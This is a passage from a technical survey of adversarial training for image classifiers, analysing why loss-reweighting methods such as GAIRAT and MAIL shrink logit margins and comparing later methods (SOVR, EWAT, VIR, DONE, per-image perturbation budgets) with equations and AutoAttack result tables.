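$$\nabla_x L_\alpha=\alpha(1-p_y)\sum_{i\neq y}q_i\,(\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y),\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{\alpha z_i}}{\sum_{j\neq y}e^{\alpha z_j}}$$

Each difference $\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y$ is the gradient of wrong class i's lead over the true class. The fractions $q_i$ sum to 1 and determine how much each wrong class counts. The factor α(1 − p_y) is positive, so it changes the length of the gradient but not the sign of any coordinate. PGD uses only the signs, so its step depends on the fractions and not on this factor, as long as the computer can represent the gradient accurately.

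For example, suppose an image has a logit of 1.0 for the true class, 0.9 for the runner-up and 0 for the other eight classes. The table shows what happens as α grows. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$. It is 0 for a certain prediction and 2.30 when all ten classes are equally likely.

| α | Scaled margin | True class's probability | Entropy | Runner-up's share of the push | α(1 − p_y) |
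|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 2.20 | 24% | 0.79 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 99.9% | 2.69 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | almost 100% | 0.0045 |

At α = 1, ordinary PGD gives 76% of the weight to eight classes that are ten times as far from overtaking the true class as the runner-up is. This can make it change a pixel in the wrong direction. Suppose raising one colour value by 0.03 brings the runner-up 0.06 closer to the true class but moves each of the other eight classes 0.03 further away. With these weights, the total effect is 0.24 × 0.06 − 0.76 × 0.03, which is negative, so PGD lowers the value and the runner-up's gap widens from 0.10 to 0.16. At α = 10, the runner-up dominates the sum, so PGD raises the value and the gap narrows to 0.04. Raising a second value with the same effect would change the prediction.

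As α increases, the direction approaches that of the CW loss, which compares the true class only with the largest wrong logit. GAIRAT's large drop in accuracy under CW therefore supports this account.

Hitaj and colleagues instead credited scaling with restoring the gradient's flow from the loss to the image. In the example, scaling does raise the gradient's length factor from 0.79 to 2.69, but this helps PGD only if gradient coordinates would otherwise be exactly zero or too small to compute accurately.

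As support, Hitaj and colleagues cited an experiment in which Croce and Hein restored a vanished gradient by dividing the logits by α. But Hitaj and colleagues multiplied GAIRAT's logits by α, so the same loss fails in opposite ways in the two cases.

Hitaj and colleagues also linked the problem to how GAIRAT rescales the loss. A weight on the loss can't directly change the direction of PGD's steps, because it multiplies the whole gradient by a positive number and leaves every sign unchanged. The weights must affect PGD indirectly, through the logits the network learns during training.

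Rounding limits how large α can usefully be. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once the scaled margin exceeds about 17. The term $(p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y$, which makes the attack lower the true class's logit, then becomes zero. At a scaled margin of about 100, the wrong classes' probabilities also round to zero, so the whole gradient is zero.

Scaling by α = 10 raises a margin of 4 to 40, but a margin of 0.3 only to 3. This may explain why α = 10 strengthened the attack on GAIRAT but weakened it on standard adversarial training, which produces much larger margins. Kanai and colleagues repeated the attack with α from 0.1 to 100 and found that MAIL's accuracy, like GAIRAT's, tended to fall as α increased.

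In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu (2025) also identified rounding and underflow, which occurs when a number is too small for the computer to represent, as important sources of error in cross-entropy attacks. Yu derived a scaling factor that minimizes these errors and reported that it gave stronger attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than cross-entropy, CW or DLR. Attacks that use the difference between two logits directly are less prone to these errors. Croce and Hein noted in their work on FAB that cross-entropy has numerical problems much earlier because it contains exponentials.

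Kanai and colleagues measured cross-entropy gradients on several models and found that GAIRAT's was the shortest and MAIL's the second shortest. They gave this as the reason both models resist PGD despite their small margins. But PGD's steps don't depend on gradient length. A short gradient can still be a sign that the gradient points the wrong way. In the pixel example, the runner-up contributes +0.014 and the other eight classes −0.023, so the contributions mostly cancel and leave −0.009, which has the wrong sign. The weighted models' largest logit gradients were longer than their cross-entropy gradients, which is consistent with such cancellation but doesn't prove it.

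### Uncertain outputs and overlapping features

Misdirected gradients explain why a weak attack misses adversarial examples, but not why those examples exist. To find the cause, Kim, Tack and colleagues examined the network's features, the values from which its last layer computes the logits. They observed that weighting methods make the features of attacked images from different classes overlap. More images then have high-entropy outputs, and an attacker can easily change their predicted labels. They found these models especially vulnerable to targeted attacks, which push an image toward one wrong class instead of all nine at once.

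The overlap resembles the cross-over mixture that motivated friendly adversarial training, in which full-strength PGD mixed the features of two classes. The overlap is more informative than the entropy, which alone is a poor measure of robustness. In the table above, multiplying the logits by ten lowers the entropy from 2.20 to 0.59 without changing the network's decisions or its adversarial examples.

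Entropy can also rank images in the wrong order within one network. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.50 for two images. For image A, one wrong class has 0.49 and the other eight share 0.01. For image B, the nine wrong classes share the remaining 0.50 equally.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest wrong probability | 0.49 | 0.056 |
| Entropy | 0.76 | 1.79 |
| Logit margin | 0.02 | 2.20 |

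Image B has more than twice the entropy of image A, but its margin is about a hundred times larger. An attacker needs only a tiny change in the logits to change image A's predicted class. Kanai and colleagues made the same objection in general terms, arguing that the logit margin is more closely related to robustness than entropy is. The two measures often agree in practice because a nearly uniform output always has a small margin. But an output with a small margin isn't always nearly uniform, as image A shows.

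### When a margin guarantees a correct answer

A large margin protects an image only if the logits can't change much within the perturbation bound. Let $L_k$ be the Lipschitz constant of class k's logit, measured in ℓ∞ distance, so that moving an image by at most ε changes this logit by at most $L_k\varepsilon$. Kanai and colleagues call an image potentially misclassified if its clean logit margin m satisfies

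$$m<(L_{\hat k}+L_y)\,\varepsilon$$

where $\hat k$ is the class with the largest Lipschitz constant.

Every other image is safe because a permitted perturbation lowers the true class's logit by at most $L_y\varepsilon$ and raises the logit of any wrong class $k$ by at most $L_k\varepsilon$. The margin therefore stays at or above $m-(L_{\hat k}+L_y)\varepsilon$, which is at least zero, so no wrong class's logit can exceed the true class's.

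Suppose both constants are 20, so that a change of 0.1 in every pixel value moves a logit by at most 2. At ε = 8/255, the threshold is 40 × 0.031, or about 1.25. An image with a margin of 2 is safe from every attack within the ball. An image with a margin of 1 has no such guarantee, but it may still be safe, because the two logits might never change by their maximum amounts at the same point.

Multiplying all the logits by ten raises the image's margin from 1 to 10, but it also raises the constants to 200 and the threshold to 12.5, so the image is exactly as vulnerable as before. A large margin therefore doesn't guarantee robustness unless the logits are also smooth, and even a small margin is sufficient if they are smooth enough.

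Training can also produce this kind of growth. Xu and colleagues pointed out that a network can fit an adversarial example by lengthening the weight vectors of its last layer instead of changing their direction. If all of these vectors and the biases grow by the same factor, every margin grows but no decision changes.

### One peak instead of two

Kanai and colleagues compared logit margins in ResNet-18 networks trained by different methods. They attacked each of 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and recorded the margin of the attacked copy. They used training images because the weights act on these directly. A positive margin means that the attack failed, and its size is how much further a better attack would have to lower it. Two networks can therefore have the same accuracy under PGD while one is much closer to failing.

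After standard adversarial training, the histogram of margins had two peaks, one near zero and one at clearly positive values. Kanai and colleagues took the images in the peak near zero to be the important ones, close to the decision boundary, and those in the other peak to be the easy ones. After training with GAIRAT, MAIL, MART or MMA, the margins were concentrated in a sharper peak near zero. Weighting apparently failed to raise the margins of the important images and lowered those of the easy ones.

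Plotting the logit margin makes the two groups visible. If only two classes have noticeable probabilities, logit margins of 5 and 10 correspond to probabilistic margins of 0.987 and 0.9999. A histogram of probabilistic margins therefore puts most correctly classified images in one narrow peak near 1, as Kanai and colleagues found. MAIL computes its weights from the probabilistic margin, so it gives almost the same weight to images with logit margins of 5 and 10.

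The average margins in the table follow the same pattern for other networks and datasets. EWAT, the method of Kim, Tack and colleagues, adds an entropy-based weight to the standard loss. All values are for attacked training images at the end of training. A negative average means that, in total over all the images, wrong classes lead by more than true classes do.

| Dataset and network | Standard | MART | EWAT | MMA | GAIRAT | MAIL |
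|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 3.66 | 3.46 | 2.25 | −0.56 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 6.96 | 5.65 | 5.69 | 2.73 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 2.41 | 1.76 | 1.36 | −2.07 | 0.68 | −0.68 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 7.55 | 8.08 | 9.32 | 4.31 | 3.91 | 1.17 |

GAIRAT, MAIL and MMA have smaller average margins than standard adversarial training in every row. The same three methods did worse than standard adversarial training under AutoAttack on every dataset. MART and EWAT are closer to standard adversarial training on both measures.

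Logit margins do not always form two well-separated peaks. On SVHN, standard adversarial training had two peaks at epoch 100 but only one at epoch 200. TRADES had two on CIFAR-10, but they were close together. A single peak therefore does not in itself indicate weakness. Its position matters more, and the average margin on SVHN was 7.55, far from zero.

Large margins on easy images may also be partly unnecessary. Li and Spratling (2025) found that a large proportion of training images with low vulnerability have excessively large margins along the direction of the attack. If an attack can lower an image's margin by at most 1.25, reducing that margin from 8 to 4 does not reduce robustness, but reducing it from 4 to 0.5 can make the image vulnerable. The weighted models' average margins are so low that many of their easy images must have lost most of their surplus margin.

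### Whether small margins cause the weakness

The histograms show that small margins correlate with low accuracy under AutoAttack, but they don't show whether either causes the other or whether overlapping features cause both. They also don't track individual images. An image with a margin near zero under GAIRAT might have been in either peak under standard adversarial training, so the claim that important images gained nothing is an inference from the shape of the histogram. Recording each image's margin under both methods would test that claim directly.

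Another possibility is that GAIRAT merely learns smaller logits. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, its average margin is about 7% of the standard one. If all its logits were scaled down to 7%, their sensitivity to the image would shrink by the same factor, and the networks would be equally robust. Ruling this out requires a measurement that combines margin and sensitivity.

The exact Lipschitz constants of a deep network are very hard to compute, so Kanai and colleagues used the gradients of the logits at the clean image. If a logit's gradient stayed constant, changing every pixel value by ε in the worst direction would change the logit by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. For a CIFAR-10 image, 3,072 values with an average absolute gradient of 0.0065 give a sum of 20. The method flags an image if

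$$m<\Big(\max_k\|\nabla_x z_k(x)\|_1+\|\nabla_x z_y(x)\|_1\Big)\varepsilon$$

where the double bars with a subscript 1 denote this sum of absolute values.

The Lipschitz constant is the largest value that the sum takes anywhere, so the sum at one image can't exceed it. Every flagged image is therefore potentially misclassified by the definition above, but the method doesn't certify the rest as safe. Suppose the sum is 20 for both logits at an image but reaches 50 nearby. If the image has a margin of 2, the method doesn't flag it, because the margin is above the local threshold of 1.25. The image is still potentially misclassified, because the threshold based on the true constants is at least 3.1. The share of flagged images is thus a lower bound on the share of potentially misclassified ones, and it doesn't estimate how many images an attack will break.

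Multiplying all the logits by a constant scales both sides of this inequality equally and leaves the share of flagged images unchanged, so the share is better evidence than the histograms. Most of the weighted methods had a larger share than standard adversarial training, so smaller logits alone do not explain their small margins. Methods with a large share on the test images also had low accuracy under AutoAttack. MMA had the longest gradients, so its logits were also especially sensitive.

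The average margin alone predicts robustness much less well. With the WideResNet, MMA's average margin was 13 times MAIL's, but their accuracies under AutoAttack differed by only 0.2 points. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, EWAT's average margin was well below that of standard adversarial training, yet EWAT was just as accurate. Part of this mismatch may arise because the average margins are from the last epoch and the accuracies are from the best one.

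### Why a larger weight adds so little margin

Kanai and colleagues used a simplified model to explain why weighting cross-entropy doesn't produce large margins. The model has one training image with K possible classes, and training moves the image's logits directly. The logits start at zero and follow gradient descent on the cross-entropy multiplied by a fixed weight w. Time t is continuous and corresponds to the number of steps times the step size.

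The wrong classes start out equal and stay equal, so each has the probability $(1-p_y)/(K-1)$. The true class's logit rises at the rate $w(1-p_y)$, and each wrong logit falls at the rate $w(1-p_y)/(K-1)$. Adding the two rates and writing $p_y$ in terms of the margin m gives

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=\frac{Kw}{K-1+e^{m}}$$

Growth slows as the margin increases, because cross-entropy has little left to gain from an image that the network already classifies confidently. The solution satisfies

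$$(K-1)\,m+e^{m}=1+Kwt$$

For large t, the exponential dominates the left side, so the margin is approximately ln(Kwt). Multiplying the weight by five therefore adds ln 5, or about 1.6 logits, to the margin, however long training continues. The margin also grew logarithmically in the two-point example of a linear classifier.

To apply the model to GAIRAT, suppose a batch contains only images that the network misclassifies before any attack and "guarded" images, which withstand all ten attack steps. With Kanai and colleagues' settings, a guarded image has about 1/56 of the weight of a misclassified one. If 19% of the batch is misclassified, the normalized weights are about 5 for the misclassified images and about 0.09 for the guarded ones. The table gives the margins that the model predicts for ten classes.

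| Training time t | Weight 0.09 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 | Average of the weighted batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 4.15 | 6.10 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 4.01 | 6.85 | 8.50 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.73 | 9.20 | 10.82 | 7.5 |

At t = 100, the large weight raises the margin of each misclassified image by 1.7 logits, while the small weight lowers the margin of each guarded image by 2.8. Guarded images also outnumber misclassified ones by more than four to one, so the average margin drops from 6.85 to 4.8. In this model, weighted cross-entropy lowers the average margin whenever the weights are unequal, average 1 and stay fixed, because each increase in weight adds less margin than the one before.

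In the table, the model predicts that images with a weight of 5 gain at least 1.6 logits, but the histograms show no sign of such a gain. The model omits several features of real training. In a real network, all images share the same parameters, so an update that helps one image can hurt another. The attack also changes as the network changes, and some images are mislabelled or too ambiguous for the network to fit. Because the model gives every image with the same weight the same margin, it also can't produce the two peaks of standard adversarial training.

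The same weakness appears in a comparison between datasets. At t = 100, the model predicts a margin of 9.1 for 100 classes and 6.85 for ten. But in experiments with a ResNet-18, the average margin was smaller on CIFAR-100 (2.41) than on CIFAR-10 (3.66). CIFAR-100 is harder, and the model has no way to represent difficulty. Kanai and colleagues tested the model on real networks by comparing cross-entropy with the one-vs-the-rest loss, but this did not test how GAIRAT's changing weights affect individual images.

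Those changing weights may explain why the margins gather near zero. While an image withstands the whole attack, GAIRAT gives it almost no weight, and updates for other images can shrink its margin because all images share the same parameters. Once the attack starts to succeed, the image's weight rises and training increases its margin again. Many images would then end up with margins near zero, where the attack barely succeeds or barely fails. This leaves them vulnerable to any attack slightly stronger than the PGD used in training.

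## Ways of favouring important examples that withstand strong attacks

Weighted cross-entropy adds little margin to vulnerable images and lets the margins of easy images shrink. Later methods instead favour some examples by changing the loss on the hardest images, using milder or differently chosen weights, or changing how far the attack may perturb each image. Under AutoAttack, most of them match standard adversarial training or do slightly better.

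### A different loss for the hardest images

Kanai and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the one-vs-the-rest loss on the images with the smallest logit margins. For logits $z_k$ and true class y, this loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{OVR}}=\ln(1+e^{-z_y})+\sum_{k\neq y}\ln(1+e^{z_k})$$

The one-vs-the-rest loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. It is low when the true class has a large positive logit and every other class has a large negative one. For the cat image with logits 2, 1 and 0, the three terms are 0.13, 1.31 and 0.69, for a total of 2.13, while the cross-entropy is 0.41. Subtracting 1 from all three logits lowers the one-vs-the-rest loss to 1.32 but leaves the cross-entropy unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

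Kanai and colleagues considered using the logit margin as the loss. They rejected it because it involves only the strongest wrong class, while under attack a different class may score higher than the true one. Unlike the one-vs-the-rest loss, it also doesn't guarantee the best possible classifier when minimized with unlimited data.

They compared the two losses in the single-image model from the previous section. With the one-vs-the-rest loss and a weight of w, every wrong logit stays equal to minus the true one, and the margin m satisfies

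$$\frac{dm}{dt}=\frac{2w}{1+e^{m/2}},\qquad \frac m2+e^{m/2}=1+wt$$

With cross-entropy and ten classes, the growth rate is $10w/(9+e^m)$. Both rates start at w, but the cross-entropy rate falls much faster as the margin m grows because its denominator contains $e^m$ instead of $e^{m/2}$. At a margin of 8, the one-vs-the-rest loss raises the margin about eleven times as fast as cross-entropy does. After long training, the margins are about 2 ln(wt) for the one-vs-the-rest loss and ln(10wt) for cross-entropy, so their ratio approaches 2 for any fixed weights. The table gives the model's predicted margins for ten classes.

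| Training time t | Cross-entropy, weight 1 | Cross-entropy, weight 5 | One-vs-the-rest, weight 0.4 | One-vs-the-rest, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.15 | 6.10 | 2.61 | 4.35 |
| 100 | 6.85 | 8.50 | 7.24 | 9.14 |
| 1,000 | 9.20 | 10.82 | 11.96 | 13.80 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.12 | 17.73 | 25.80 | 27.63 |

By t = 1,000, the one-vs-the-rest loss with a weight of 0.4 has produced a larger margin than cross-entropy with a weight of 5.

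Kanai and colleagues tested this by adversarially training real networks with each loss, giving every image a weight of 1. At the end of training on CIFAR-10, the average margin with the one-vs-the-rest loss was 1.87 times as large as with the other loss for a ResNet-18, and 1.78 times as large for a WideResNet-34-10. The ratio was 1.76 on SVHN and 1.56 on CIFAR-100. These results agree only loosely with the predicted factor of 2, though Kanai and colleagues considered the agreement good. In the theoretical model, the ratio approaches 2 so slowly that, with ten classes, it reaches 1.87 only at a t of about 10¹⁴.

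The model does help explain the lower ratio on CIFAR-100. With 100 classes, cross-entropy raises the margin faster up to about 7.8, compared with 2.8 for ten classes. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the network trained with cross-entropy did have larger margins early on.

### Switching between the two losses

The full method, switching one-vs-the-rest loss (SOVR), applies the new loss to only part of each batch:

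1. Attack every image with PGD on the cross-entropy, as in standard adversarial training.
2. Compute the logit margin of each attacked copy and select the M% with the smallest margins.
3. Multiply the one-vs-the-rest loss of the selected copies by a constant λ, use ordinary cross-entropy for the others, and update the network with the average.

In a batch of 128 images with M = 40, the new loss applies to 51. The other 77 keep their full cross-entropy, whereas GAIRAT would give the guarded images among them almost no weight. The selection adds almost no computation because both losses use the same attacked copies.

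Applying the new loss to every image works less well. As M increased, the average margin on the training images kept growing, but so did the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was highest at M = 40. Kanai and colleagues attributed the decline beyond this point to overfitting on the easy images. These images already have large margins, which the one-vs-the-rest loss keeps increasing after cross-entropy has nearly stopped doing so. Raising λ also increased the margins and widened the gap, and eventually brought no further gain on test images.

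Larger margins help only if the logits don't become more sensitive to the image, so Kanai and colleagues also measured the gradients of the logits. With SOVR, these were about as large as with standard adversarial training. SOVR also lowered the share of images whose margins were too small relative to their gradients, although only slightly on CIFAR-100. Compared with standard adversarial training, it raised the average margin on attacked training images from CIFAR-10 by 19% with the ResNet-18 and 23% with the WideResNet, but by only about 1% or less on CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

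SOVR can also replace the clean cross-entropy in TRADES. This version, TSOVR, selects images by their clean margins and leaves the divergence term unchanged. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and network | Standard adversarial training | SOVR | TRADES | TSOVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.8% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 51.9% | 53.1% | 52.9% | 53.3% |
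| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 45.6% | 48.5% | 49.4% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 23.7% | 24.3% | 23.2% | 24.6% |

SOVR beat standard adversarial training in every row, by 0.6 to 2.9 points, and Kanai and colleagues found the differences statistically significant. They tuned M and λ for each dataset, using a grid search for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Standard adversarial training has neither setting, so tuning may explain a small part of the gain.

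The comparison with TRADES is closer. SOVR was ahead by 0.6 points with the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and by 1.1 on CIFAR-100, but 0.9 behind on SVHN. The two methods were about equal when using the WideResNet. TSOVR improved on TRADES by 0.4 to 1.4 points but lost 0.2 to 2.2 points of clean accuracy, so some of its gain may come from trading clean accuracy for robustness. SOVR's clean accuracy stayed within a point of standard adversarial training's.

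Testing SOVR only with PGD would have wrongly suggested that it was less robust than standard adversarial training. With the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, SOVR reached 50.9% accuracy under the 100-step PGD attack, compared with 52.5% for standard adversarial training, but under CW it reached 51.5%, compared with 50.0%. SOVR's accuracy was only 1.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, a third of the drop for standard adversarial training.

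Kanai and colleagues also tested the networks at larger perturbation bounds than they had used in training. At 12/255, the ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack was 28.6% with standard adversarial training, 30.3% with SOVR, 30.6% with TRADES and 31.9% with TSOVR. At 16/255, SOVR's lead over standard adversarial training shrank to 0.7 points, and TRADES was 1.7 points ahead of SOVR. SOVR therefore still outperformed standard adversarial training at these larger bounds, but it no longer outperformed TRADES.

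### Milder weights based on entropy

Kim, Tack and colleagues blamed the failure of earlier weighting methods on uncertain outputs, and their entropy-weighted adversarial training (EWAT) gives more weight to images with such outputs. If $H_i$ is the entropy of the network's output on attacked image i and $\bar H$ is the average entropy in the batch, the loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(1+\frac{H_i}{\bar H}\Big)L(\theta,\tilde x_i,y_i)$$

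The 1 in the brackets keeps every image in training. An image with zero entropy has a weight of 1, half the average of 2, and an image with three times the average entropy has a weight of 4. These weights are much more even than GAIRAT's.

Kanai and colleagues trained EWAT themselves, with a learning-rate schedule that suited it better than the one they used for other methods. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was within 0.3 points of that of standard adversarial training with both networks on CIFAR-10 and with the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, it reached 47.6%, a gain of 2.0 points. EWAT thus avoids the large losses of GAIRAT and MAIL, but it improves on standard adversarial training on only one of the three datasets.

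### Weights based on vulnerability and information loss

Fakorede and colleagues argued that GAIRAT and MAIL fail because they nearly remove the less vulnerable images from training. Their vulnerability-aware instance reweighting (VIR) combines two measures and adds a minimum weight β:

$$\omega_i=\alpha\,e^{-\gamma p_y(x_i)}\,D(x_i,\tilde x_i)+\beta$$

The exponential is large when the network gives the true class a low probability on the clean image. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images, so it measures how much the attack changes the prediction. VIR uses the value of D but doesn't train the network to reduce it.

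VIR-AT multiplies the cross-entropy of standard adversarial training by the weight, with α = 7, γ = 10 and β = 0.007. If the network gives a clean image's true class a probability of 0.95 and D is 0.1, the weight is about 0.007, almost exactly the minimum. If the probability is 0.30 and D is 0.5, the weight is 0.18, about 26 times as large. The published algorithm doesn't rescale these weights to average 1. If the code doesn't either, switching from a weight of 1 to the VIR weights at epoch 76 also acts like a large cut in the learning rate.

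VIR-TRADES applies the weight to the divergence term, with α = 8, γ = 3 and β = 1.6. These settings give the same two images weights of 1.65 and 3.2, a ratio of only about 2. Fakorede and colleagues ran the evaluation themselves and trained each network four times. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and network | Standard adversarial training | VIR-AT | TRADES | VIR-TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
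| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 47.92% | 48.21% | 48.32% | 51.03% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 51.90% | 51.94% | 53.09% | 54.55% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 45.94% | 45.91% | 45.64% | 50.06% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.75% | 24.73% | 24.83% | 26.25% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 18.06% | 18.42% | 16.81% | 18.68% |

VIR-AT raised the ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.58% to 56.42% under the 100-step PGD attack, but again the gain almost disappeared under AutoAttack, which is stronger.

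VIR-TRADES gained 1.4 to 4.4 points, but its divergence term was also stronger. For the ResNet-18, TRADES multiplied the divergence by 4, while VIR-TRADES multiplied it by at least 8 (a constant of 5 times a weight of at least 1.6). As with MAIL-TRADES, some of the gain may therefore come from trading clean accuracy for robustness. On SVHN, where VIR-TRADES gained the most, its clean accuracy fell by 2.9 points. In Kanai and colleagues' experiments, unweighted TRADES with a constant of 6 came within 0.7 points of VIR-TRADES on that dataset. Running TRADES without weights and with a constant of 8 or more would measure how much the weights contribute.

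Fakorede and colleagues also tested the two measures separately with the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In standard adversarial training, weighting by the exponential alone raised accuracy under PGD by 2.9 points but lowered it under AutoAttack from 47.92% to 45.48%. Weighting by the divergence alone left AutoAttack accuracy at 47.95%. In TRADES, the exponential alone raised AutoAttack accuracy to 49.95% but lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points, to 77.95%. The divergence alone lowered AutoAttack accuracy to 46.77%. The full formula, which is also the only version with a minimum weight, did better than either part.

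### Weights from an optimization problem

Most weighting methods use a formula that their designers chose by intuition. *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* derives the weights from distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model for the least favourable mixture of the training examples. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on attacked image i, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)-r\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\ln(nw_i)$$

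where the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. The first sum rewards putting weight on images with a high loss. The second is the divergence of the weights from equal weights, so r controls how uneven they may become. With r = 0, the image with the largest loss gets all the weight. As r grows, the weights approach equality. The inner maximum has an exact solution:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/r}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/r}}$$

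With cross-entropy as the loss, the weight is proportional to the true class's probability raised to the power −1/r. At r = 1, an image whose true class has a probability of 0.1 under attack gets nine times the weight of one with a probability of 0.9. Its cross-entropy gradient with respect to the true class's logit is already nine times as large, so its weighted gradient is 81 times as large.

The method, called DONE, makes the problem "doubly robust" by choosing the worst perturbation of each image as well as the worst weights. Under standard assumptions, its training algorithm provably converges to a point where the gradient of the training objective is zero. This does not guarantee accuracy on new images. A mislabelled image with a high loss also still gets a large weight.

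The paper's own evaluation covers three versions of DONE, which differ in how they compute the attack. On CIFAR-10, the best version reached 45.58% under AutoAttack, compared with 45.22% for standard adversarial training, and the other two reached 44.41% and 44.20%. Under PGD-20, all three beat standard adversarial training by more than 8 points. AutoAttack accuracy rose more on SVHN, from 46.27% to as much as 49.13%, and on STL-10, a small set of larger photographs, from 32.58% to 34.59%. On a set of German traffic signs, both tested versions scored slightly below standard adversarial training. The paper doesn't compare DONE with TRADES.

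DONE is also meant to help with the classes on which robust networks do worst. For the weakest 30% of CIFAR-10 classes, accuracy under the PGD-20 attack rose from 28.35% with standard adversarial training to 40.13% with the version of DONE that did best under AutoAttack. But PGD-20 overstated DONE's average gain, so the true improvement for these classes may be much smaller.

The same evaluation tests a method by Zeng and colleagues that learns during training how to turn margins into weights. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 40.9%, more than four points below standard adversarial training. It also scored lower in a later comparison using a WideResNet-34-10, at 50.01% against 51.92%. Learning the weights or deriving them from an optimization problem therefore doesn't by itself prevent the failures of GAIRAT and MAIL.

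### A separate perturbation budget for each image

The later comparison comes from Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, who left the weights equal and varied the perturbation bound instead. Their margin-weighted perturbation budget sets the bound for image i to

$$\varepsilon_i=\varepsilon\,e^{\alpha\,\mathrm{PM}_i}$$

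where $\mathrm{PM}_i$ is the probabilistic margin on the clean image and ε is 8/255. With α = 0.58, the value for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, an image on the decision boundary keeps the usual bound. One that the network classifies correctly with complete confidence gets 14.3/255, and one that it misclassifies with complete confidence gets 4.5/255. Easy images therefore face a stronger attack and hard images a weaker one. This is almost the reverse of loss weighting, and for hard images it resembles friendly adversarial training.

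Fakorede and colleagues argued that the same perturbation raises the loss more on an image whose loss is already high, so an easy image needs a larger perturbation to produce a useful adversarial example. This tends to hold, but if the network's output is flat around a misclassified image, no perturbation in that region raises its loss. A second version of the method replaces the margin with a measure of how far the other classes' probabilities are from the true class's probability. This measure is never negative, so the perturbation bound never falls below 8/255.

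Unlike MMA, the margin-weighted budget doesn't require searching for the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary, and it lets the attack push an image well past that boundary. In the team's own evaluation with a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, MMA reached 44.52% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the margin-weighted budget reached 54.16%. The table gives more of the team's AutoAttack results, averaged over three runs, with "Budget" referring to the margin-weighted version.

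| Dataset and network | Standard adversarial training | With budget | TRADES | With budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 47.95% | 49.96% | 48.96% | 50.73% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 51.92% | 54.16% | 53.06% | 54.38% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 45.94% | 49.73% | 46.45% | 50.11% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 17.91% | 19.75% | 16.82% | 18.15% |

The budget improved both methods in every row, by 1.3 to 3.8 points. Clean accuracy never fell by more than about a point, and on Tiny ImageNet it rose by more than two, so a trade-off with clean accuracy can't explain the gains. Accuracy also rose under attacks that don't use the network's gradients. With standard adversarial training and the WideResNet, it went from 60.12% to 61.15% under Square and from 61.05% to 63.07% under SPSA.

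However, the training schedule changed too. The team trained the first 80 of 110 epochs with a bound of 4/255 and introduced individual budgets only afterwards, because a large bound early in training makes optimization harder. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues had already gained 1.6 points with a ResNet-18 by gradually raising a single bound. After epoch 80, most correctly classified images also face a bound above 8/255, which can improve robustness even when every image has the same bound. A comparison with a run on the same schedule that gives every image the average budget would isolate the effect of the individual budgets.

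### Weights for learning from a robust teacher

In adversarial distillation, a small network, the student, learns to match the outputs of a large robust network, the teacher, on attacked images. This is another response to limited capacity, since it aims to produce a robust network small enough for ordinary devices. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, found that a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. They used the same distillation method to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of several teachers. In the table, the transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made against the student that also work against the teacher. The last column shows the drop in the student's accuracy under PGD-20 from its best checkpoint to its last.

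| Teacher | Teacher under AutoAttack | Student under AutoAttack | Transfer rate | Student's drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 98.1% | 0.15 points |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 67.7% | 0.20 points |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 19.9% | 5.44 points |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 14.9% | 7.01 points |

Bartoldson and colleagues set their 2024 record with the WideResNet-94-16. Its student was about four points less robust than a ResNet-18 usually is after standard adversarial training without a teacher.

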